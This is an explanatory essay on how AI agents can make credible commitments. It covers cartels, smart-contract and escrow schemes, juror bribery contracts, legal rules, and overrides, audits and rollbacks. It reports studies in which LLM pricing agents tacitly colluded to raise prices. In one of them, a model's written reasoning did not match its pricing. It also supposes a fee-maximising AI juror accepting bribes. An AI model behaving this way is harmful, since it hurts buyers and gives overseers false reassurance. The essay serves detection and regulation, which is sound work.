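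A cartel is much easier to sustain when its members can detect cheating quickly. Suppose the two sellers compete repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each one. They charge $2 until one of them is sure that the other has undercut it, and $1 from then on. A seller that loses its customers may need *k* rounds to be sure of the reason, because demand could have fallen instead. An undercutter earns 3 in each of the first *k* rounds and 1 in each later round, so its expected total is (3 − 2*p*ᵏ)/(1 − *p*). Charging $2 throughout earns 2/(1 − *p*), so undercutting isn't more profitable if *p*ᵏ is at least one half. The cartel is therefore stable when *p* is at least 50% if detection takes one round, 84% if it takes four, and 93% if it takes ten.

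Cong and He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model how blockchains can both increase competition and help sellers collude. Smart contracts can make up for buyers' lack of information about a new seller, for example by guaranteeing a refund if the goods don't arrive. This helps new sellers enter the market, which benefits buyers. But the parties that maintain the ledger have to share information to agree on what it contains. If these parties are sellers, the information can help them collude by making it easier to detect when one of them breaks their agreement. Because of these opposing effects, buyers can gain or lose overall.

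A blockchain makes cartel members' behaviour more visible to each other, but Schrepel argues that it can also hide the cartel from everyone else. On a public blockchain, anyone can see the transactions, but the parties use pseudonyms and don't have to reveal what a payment is for. On a private one, outsiders may not know the ledger exists, and the members may be able to delete its records.

Smart contracts also have drawbacks for cartels. They cannot easily adapt when costs or demand change, and expelling a member may destabilise the whole agreement. A contract also doesn't control what a seller charges outside the blockchain. It needs a data feed to report those prices, and whoever runs the feed could become a witness against the cartel. Schrepel's cartels are hypothetical, and RealPage's service did not need a blockchain.

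### Paying for votes

A smart contract can also pay outsiders to act against the people who rely on them. Someone can use one to buy votes, and a bidder in an auction can use a side contract to persuade the others to bid almost nothing, as described earlier.

Suppose jurors in an escrow dispute each earn 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, as in some blockchain arbitration services. A dishonest seller deploys a contract that promises 1.1 to every juror who votes for the seller, but pays only if the seller *loses*. One juror's earnings are then:

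| This juror's vote | Majority votes for the seller | Majority votes for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| For the seller | 1 | 1.1 |
| For the buyer | 0 | 1 |

A juror does better by voting for the seller in both cases. If all the jurors do so, the seller wins and the contract pays nothing. The seller only has to lock up enough money to make the promise credible. Human jurors might refuse out of honesty, or because a scandal would ruin the service. An AI juror instructed to maximise its fees would have no such reason unless its principal gave it one.

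Some contracts already pay for votes. On Ethereum, services such as Votium pay holders of voting tokens to influence how the exchange Curve distributes its rewards. This isn't necessarily harmful, because the payments are public and the voters own their votes, but the same method would work for bribing jurors or the people who maintain a ledger.

### Deposits that police a cartel

As in the slot trade, deposits can make cooperation strictly dominant. Each of the two sellers would have to deposit just over $1,000, which it would lose if it charged $1. In a similar example from Schrepel, four companies each pay ten tokens into a smart contract. The contract redistributes the tokens according to how well each company complies and requires companies that deviate to pay in more.

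Collusion through escrow is easiest when prices are public. If sellers can offer secret discounts, the escrow holder will make more mistakes about who cheated, so the deposits have to be larger. As with the slot trade, the scheme is worth joining only if a seller that cheats is more than twice as likely to lose its deposit as one that complies.

Buyers who negotiate individual prices in private can make a cartel harder to police. This is more realistic for business buyers than for consumers, who usually pay the advertised price.

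### Conditional pricing without an agreement

Programs that read each other's code could keep prices high without any hub, deposit or message. Suppose two sellers publish their pricing programs, and both happen to be versions of FairBot. Each program charges $2 if it can prove that the other will too, and $1 otherwise. Both will charge $2, even if the companies have never spoken. The programs may not need full access to each other's code, since Duclaux and colleagues found that partial transparency can be enough.

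Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach tacit collusion, where competitors keep prices high without an agreement. But publishing a program might itself count as communication. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) quote a law firm in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that advises companies not to disclose how their pricing algorithms work, because regulators might see this as a way of communicating with competitors.

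The type of program could affect how much evidence of collusion investigators find. Copy-matching requires identical texts, so companies would probably have to agree on one beforehand, and investigators might find evidence of that agreement. Two companies could write versions of FairBot without agreeing on a text. But an investigator could still read the line that makes the price depend on a competitor's program, and ask why a company that sets its prices independently would need it.

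### High prices without any device

Pricing agents that run on language models can also reach high prices when they cannot read each other's code. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents compete for 300 rounds. In every round, each agent set a price and then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

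In the main experiment, agents running on GPT-4 received one of two prompts. The first repeated that they should not undermine profitability. The second pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first raised them further, with profits close to those of a monopoly. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for the second prompt and for a later test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2.

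| | Price | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| One monopolist controlling both companies | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was one of the causes. They reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting the competitor. On average, the first kind raised the agent's next price by 0.039 and the second lowered it by 0.038. Agents can therefore collude even if their principals never intended it, and a principal who asks may get false reassurance. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

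In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents (2024)*, agents that sold several products divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents could communicate and used this to collude.

However, prices can be high without anyone enforcing them. In a cartel, a member that cuts its price can expect the others to punish it. Tran and Yu test for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the rival's response with what it does in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. Even without collusion, a company that cares only about its current profit would match 29–44% of the cut.

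Tran and Yu tested nine language models without further training, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but just two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Most of the other high prices came from fixed habits, such as rules that depended on the currency unit. Fish and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, but Tran and Yu note that companies that don't collude can also behave this way.

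Training can produce agents that keep prices high with or without punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) against two types of rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but not to punish cuts. It learned to match cuts when trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. When copies of each trained agent played each other, both types could earn about 96% of what a cartel would gain. But only the agent trained against the undercutting rival could enforce the high price, and it did so reliably in just four of nine training runs.

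When nothing enforces high prices, any seller can undercut them. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A commitment device could remove that advantage by punishing undercutting, which most of these agents don't do themselves. Experiments without devices may therefore underestimate how stable collusion could become.

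### What an outsider can see

Each form of collusion leaves different evidence:

| How sellers keep prices high | What an investigator could find | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A common pricing hub | Contracts with the hub, the data it collects, its advice | Whether the hub raised prices |
| Smart contracts | Code and payments on a public ledger | Who the parties are, or whether a private ledger exists |
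| Escrow | Deposits and payments between competitors | Why the money changed hands |
| Programs that read each other | Code that depends on a competitor's program | Whether there was an agreement |
| Language models with no device | Prices, prompts and the models' written reasoning | Whether anyone would punish a price cut |

A hub is probably the easiest to discover because it has to explain its service to customers. RealPage's practices became widely known through a 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, two years before the federal lawsuit. Prices are visible in many markets whatever the device, so unusual patterns can suggest a cartel even if its contracts are secret, but they cannot prove one, as Tran and Yu's results illustrate.

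Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading what a model writes before it sets a price is not a sufficient test either. They studied nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model wrote that it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price.

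### Weighing the remedies

Banning commitment devices between competitors would prevent some collusion, but it would also prevent companies A and B from swapping slots when the swap harms nobody. More targeted remedies are meant to make collusion harder to carry out or easier to detect.

The RealPage settlement limits what competitors learn about each other. In the repeated price game, delaying this information makes a cartel harder to sustain, because undercutting stays profitable for longer. But governments can't hide advertised prices from sellers without also hiding them from buyers, who need them to compare offers. It seems more practical to restrict confidential data, and to have companies that don't compete in a market maintain its ledgers.

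Variety among pricing agents may also help limit collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent facing one that cared only about immediate profit settled at a price of $1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. The agents that Fish and colleagues paired with different prompts still charged more than the competitive price, so variety seems to reduce collusion without eliminating it. Variety would also be hard to require, since companies choose their own models and prompts, and all have reason to prefer patient agents.

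Audits like Tran and Yu's can distinguish an enforced cartel from a habit, and the two need different remedies. A better prompt or a different model may end a habit, but an enforced cartel persists because deviating is unprofitable. The copied agent sees the same history as the original, so it has little basis for recognising the test. An auditor needs access to the agents and a way to simulate the market. Commercial models also make the comparison noisier. Even without a forced price cut, two copies gave the same answer in only 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's models, compared with 94–98% for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves.

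Competition authorities rely heavily on cartel members who confess. Under leniency programmes, a company that reports its own cartel can avoid some or all of the fine. Schrepel quotes OECD figures linking more than 90% of the US Justice Department's penalties to investigations that such companies assisted. But leniency applications in Europe fell from 46 in 2014 to 24 in 2016, and Schrepel expects smart contracts to reduce them further by building trust among members and giving them other ways to leave the cartel. A deposit that members forfeit by reporting the cartel could also reduce applications, because leniency would have to be worth more than the deposit. Expecting fewer applications, Schrepel recommends that authorities put more effort into monitoring markets themselves.

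Leniency does not help against tacit collusion between pricing agents, because the agents' principals may not know about it and have no agreement to confess. Authorities could still hold companies responsible for detecting it. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

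## What each device leaves for humans to inspect, stop or undo

A company can answer for what its agent does only if people can find out what happened and do something about it. Commitment devices can make this harder, because the other side has little reason to rely on a promise that someone can cancel at any time.

Principals, regulators and courts may want to see a device's rule beforehand, follow its use, stop it, reverse its effects, and hold someone liable. The table shows who would typically have each of these powers over five versions of the devices.

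| Device | See the rule | Follow its use | Stop it | Reverse its effects | Hold someone liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed mediator | Anyone, if the licence requires publication | Regulator, through the mediator's records | Mediator or regulator | Mediator, for assets it still holds | The mediator |
| Pausable or upgradeable smart contract | Anyone, until the next upgrade | Anyone, on a public ledger | Whoever holds the special keys | Key holders, for assets still in the contract | Key holders, if anyone can identify them |
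| Immutable smart contract | Anyone | Anyone, on a public ledger | Nobody, unless the ledger's operators step in | The same | Perhaps the parties or the author |
| Escrow agent under a court's authority | The parties | The parties and the court | The court, or both parties together | The court, by ordering repayment | The escrow agent and the party in breach |
| Published agent code that its owner can change | Anyone, but only the current version | The owner | The owner | Usually only with the other side's help | The owner |

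Letting people inspect a rule and monitor its use doesn't weaken a commitment, and it gives the other side more reason to trust it. But letting people stop the rule or reverse its effects can weaken the commitment, because they may cancel the penalty that kept an agent honest.

### What an override costs

An override is the power of a person or authority to stop, change or reverse what a commitment device does. In the slot trade, a deposit of 1 removes the gain from defecting if a defector always loses it. But if someone cancels the penalty with probability *q*, a defector loses only (1 − *q*)*d* on average. This has to be at least 1, so

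*d* ≥ 1/(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the override cancels the penalty (*q*) | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | No deposit works |

A competition authority could use the same effect against a cartel. If it cancelled half of the fines that two colluding sellers had agreed on, the sellers would need deposits twice as large.

If the holder of an override can use it at will, the other side may have no idea what *q* is. *q* can also change after a defection, because the defector then has a reason to pressure the holder. A's agent gains 1 by keeping its slot, so it profits from defecting if it can get its deposit back for less than 1. If company A controls the override, *q* is effectively 100%, and the deposit gives the other side no more assurance than a promise would.

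Requiring both companies to agree to an override doesn't fully solve this. Suppose B's agent transfers its slot, A's agent keeps its own, and the escrow holder is about to destroy A's deposit. Both companies gain if B agrees to release the deposit in return for half of it. A then loses only *d*/2, so the deposit has to be at least 2, just as when *q* is 50%. If the forfeited deposit goes to B instead of being destroyed, B has no reason to agree, but it has a reason to accuse A falsely.

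An override limited to stated conditions weakens the commitment less, because defecting doesn't bring those conditions about. For example, the escrow holder could return all deposits if the data centre fails, which happens on 4% of days. The smallest deposit needed then rises only to 1.04. This holds only if A can't cause or fake a failure.

A careful review can even reduce the deposit. An escrow holder that penalises 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators needs a deposit of at least 1.25. The table compares two ways of overriding its decisions:

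| Override | Defectors who still lose their deposit | Cooperators who still lose theirs | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 1.25 |
| At will, cancelling half of all penalties | 45% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Review that cancels 80% of wrongful penalties and 5% of deserved ones | 85.5% | 2% | 1.2 |

The review lowers the required deposit because it saves 8% of cooperators from a penalty but only 4.5% of defectors. If it saved a larger share of defectors than of cooperators, the required deposit would rise.

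The five devices differ in how freely someone can override them. A court usually has to give legal grounds for releasing a deposit, and the losing side may be able to appeal. A regulator may be able to suspend a mediator only for reasons stated in the mediator's licence. The holder of a contract's special keys may face no such limits. A company that can change its agent's code after the other side has read it faces none either, so published code needs to be backed by attestation at the moment of the trade or by an asset the agent has already handed over.

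### Opportunism and mistakes

A commitment that binds the principal as well as the agent stops a company from taking the other side's slot and then disowning its agent's promise. But it can also lock in the agent's mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and commits funds to a project the user doesn't support.

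Suppose company A has a deadline on Monday that its agent doesn't know about, so its Monday slot is worth 12 to it instead of 1. Swapping that slot for one worth 2 leaves A 10 worse off. If this happens with probability *m*, and A otherwise gains 1 from the trade, a binding trade is better on average than no trade only if 1 − *m* is greater than 10*m*, so the agent has to be wrong less than about 9% of the time.

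The damage also depends on the device. A smart contract that holds A's token will send it to B whatever A discovers in the meantime. If A has instead put down a deposit of 1.5, it can keep its slot and forfeit the deposit, a much smaller loss than 10. B has transferred its own slot and gets no slot in return, but if it receives the forfeited deposit, it ends up with 1.5, more than the 1 it would have had without a trade. A deposit thus lets the principal back out at a known loss, unless the deposit is too large to be worth forfeiting.

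A person can also catch the mistake before the agent commits. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight layer" for a system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and lets someone provide it, for example by rejecting an action. A manager at company A can reject the trade before the token enters the contract without making the contract less credible, because B relies only on what A has already locked in.

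For the same reason, it matters whether the commitment is inside or outside the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down. If the commitment is a token in a contract, the trade will go ahead even if the user shuts the agent down, which they can do at any time. Companies can therefore keep full control over their agents and still make credible promises, as long as they back the promises with assets that the agents no longer hold.

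Reviewing actions beforehand doesn't always work, because people ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Chan and colleagues also suspect that AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict profitable activities, such as financial transactions. For very small trades, setting a spending limit in advance is probably more realistic than having a person approve each one.

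### Pausing and upgrading a contract

A pausable smart contract has a function that lets the holder of a particular key suspend transfers. An upgradeable contract typically consists of two contracts. Users deal with the first, which stays at a fixed address, holds the assets and forwards each request to the second, which contains the rules. An administrator can replace the second contract without moving the assets.

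Upgrades allow repairs, which nobody can make to an immutable contract, but they also let an administrator rewrite a deal. In the slot trade, an administrator who sided with company A could install a rule that returns A's token and still sends B's token to A, even if B's agent had read and understood every line of the earlier version.

A delay can prevent this. Suppose every upgrade takes effect two days after the administrator publishes it, and a trade takes one day from the first payment to the swap. Any upgrade that could affect a trade is then public before either company pays in. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, so designers may combine it with a pause that works immediately. They can also require several independent people, such as three out of five, to approve a change.

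Pausing a contract can also do harm, depending on the rule for what happens to the assets afterwards. Suppose someone pauses the contract on Sunday, before the swap, and restarts it on Tuesday morning. A gets the Tuesday slot, worth 2, while B gets a Monday slot that has already expired, so A benefits from the pause. A better contract would return both tokens if the swap hasn't happened by Sunday night, leaving each company with a slot worth 1.

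### The EU's stop requirement

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act requires some smart contracts to have a stop function. It covers contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. The duties fall on the vendor of an application that uses such contracts or, if there is no vendor, on a business that deploys them for others. The contract must:

- control access, avoid errors and withstand manipulation
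- include functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, especially to prevent future accidental transactions
- allow someone to archive its code and past transactions if it has to end
- match the terms of the agreement it carries out

The vendor or business has to assess the contract against these requirements and declare that it complies, which makes it responsible for compliance.

The slot trade would probably fall outside Article 36, because it concerns computing time. An escrow contract for selling a dataset could fall within it if a business deployed the contract for its customers. The article requires a way to stop future transactions but not to reverse past ones. It doesn't specify who may use the stop function or for what reasons. A vendor could apparently comply with either an override usable at will or one limited to emergencies, although the two would affect the commitment very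 differently.

In March 2023, before the law was final, CoinDesk's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council’s Data Act Draft* reported critics' fears that most smart contracts could not meet the requirement. A contract that nobody can change or stop clearly does not meet it.

The requirement may soon be repealed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable. Legislators dealt with the package's AI rules separately (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). Those rules became law in summer 2026, but the part containing the change to Article 36 did not. Member states agreed their position on that part only in October, and negotiations with the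 European Parliament were due to come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A coalition of rights groups was still appealing to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Article 36 was therefore still in force in early December 2026.

### Whose contract it is

Most trades between agents have nothing to do with Article 36, so ordinary contract law has to settle whom an agent's promise binds. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with it describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. The main rules are:

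- A contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because they depend on a data feed.
- The parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- This remains true even if the outcome was unexpected.
- A party cannot excuse a breach of the law just by pointing out that it used an automated system.

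In the slot trade, these rules would attribute the promise to company A even if nobody at A knew that its agent had made it. The firm that supplied the agent would not normally become a party to the contract, although A might have a claim against the supplier. If it's unclear who used the agent, the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled it and who benefited.

Even when it is clear whose action it was, the model law leaves other rules, such as those on mistakes or liability, to determine who has to pay for the consequences.

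An optional article works like an override with stated conditions. Suppose A's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers a slot worth $1,000 for $10. B may not rely on the offer if A could not reasonably have expected it and B knew or should have known that A did not expect it. A cannot use the article to get out of an ordinary bad bargain or a planned defection, but it could still pretend that a planned defection was a malfunction. If this succeeded one time in ten, the deposit in the slot trade would have to rise to 1.11.

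The article is harder to apply if B also uses an agent, because perhaps nobody at B knew about the offer. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could reveal what its user intended or knew, but left the question to judges. Companies that want a firmer commitment can agree that the article doesn't apply to them.

Lawyers are still working out the details. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, but the European Law Institute had not approved them at the time. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts, including this one.

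### Finding the responsible person

Rules about whose contract it is don't help B if B cannot find out who used the agent. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to their drivers.

A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only for certain purposes, such as a lawsuit. Chan and colleagues also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. If A's agent hands the trade to a sub-agent that then keeps the slot, an ID could link the sub-agent to the agent that created it.

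Liability can replace part of a deposit. Suppose B's agent transfers its slot and A's agent keeps its own, so B loses the 2 it would have had from mutual cooperation. If B has a 40% chance of finding A and winning damages of 2, A can expect to lose 0.8. A deposit of 0.2 is then enough to remove the rest of A's gain of 1 from exploiting B. An anonymous agent would have to deposit the full 1.

Identification can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Stolen records could expose users, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use an agent's ID to single it out and trick it into transferring money. Chan and colleagues therefore don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents.

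### Undoing a trade

Chan and colleagues use the term "rollback" for voiding or undoing an agent's action, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Agents could build rollbacks into their contracts. For example, two companies could agree to reverse a trade if an independent monitor finds that one company's agent manipulated the other's into ignoring its instructions. Such a clause may make both companies more willing to trade, and the commitment stays intact in every other case.

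Some effects are impossible to undo. Once B has used the Monday slot, A can't get it back and can only receive compensation. Escrow can help by holding the payment until the objection period ends, but the seller then has to wait for its money. Chan and colleagues expect some businesses to resist rollbacks because frequent reversals would make demand harder to predict.

Easy reversal can also make companies careless. Suppose checking an agent's work costs 0.1 per trade and prevents a mistake that has a 5% chance of happening and would cost 4. For a company that pays for its own mistakes, checking avoids an average loss of 0.2, which is more than the check costs. If someone else reverses mistakes for free, the company does better by not checking. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this through insurance terms. In this example, the company would have to bear at least the first 2 of any loss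 for checking to cover its cost, since 5% of 2 is 0.1.

### Power in the hands of a mediator

A licensed mediator does well in the first table because regulators know whom to inspect and sue. But if most agents use the same mediator, a regulator may hesitate to suspend it even with good reason, because so many trades depend on it. The mediator then has less reason to fear suspension. In the slot trade, cooperation raises the two companies' total payoff by 2. If one mediator handles 1,000 such trades a day, suspending it for a day would reduce the companies' total payoff by 2,000. If ten mediators of equal size shared those trades, suspending one would reduce it by only 200, and that mediator's customers might be able to switch to another.

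Large mediators may also be hard to avoid. A communication protocol becomes more useful as more agents use it, and Chan and colleagues warn that organisations could design protocols to benefit themselves financially at others' expense. A mediator that also stores the agents' identities has a record of who traded with whom and on what terms. Splitting these tasks between organisations would limit what any one of them can do, but each additional organisation also has to be reliable.

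A licence doesn't help much if nobody checks the licence holder. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate.

Smart contracts can also concentrate power this way. Someone who can replace a contract's rules at will has much the same power as a mediator, but may have no licence, public name or duty to explain decisions. If the contract is immutable, nobody can replace its rules after release, but its author still chose them.

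### Code that few people can read

Publishing a contract's code protects its users only if someone reads it. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that people without special expertise may be unable to read terms written in code. Under the model law, their inability to read the terms doesn't by itself prevent the contract from binding them.

Someone is more likely to examine a contract closely if many companies use it. If 1,000 companies use the same contract and each has an independent 0.1% chance of examining it closely, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That company might warn the others. If two agents write a contract for a single trade, the chance is 0.2%. Agents that trade often may therefore do better with a few standard contracts than with a new one for every deal, even if the standard terms fit less well. However, a flaw in a standard contract would affect far more companies.

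A language model can now explain a smart contract to people who cannot read code, but they then depend on its explanation. Two companies that use the same model may overlook the same flaw. The explanation could also describe the code correctly but leave out that an administrator can later replace that code.

Companies can also write the terms in ordinary language and use the code only to carry them out, which is already common according to UNCITRAL's guide. People can then understand what the companies agreed, and a court can compare it with what the code did. But if the code departs from the written terms, it may have moved the assets long before a court decides, so the companies should agree beforehand which version counts and who has to return what.
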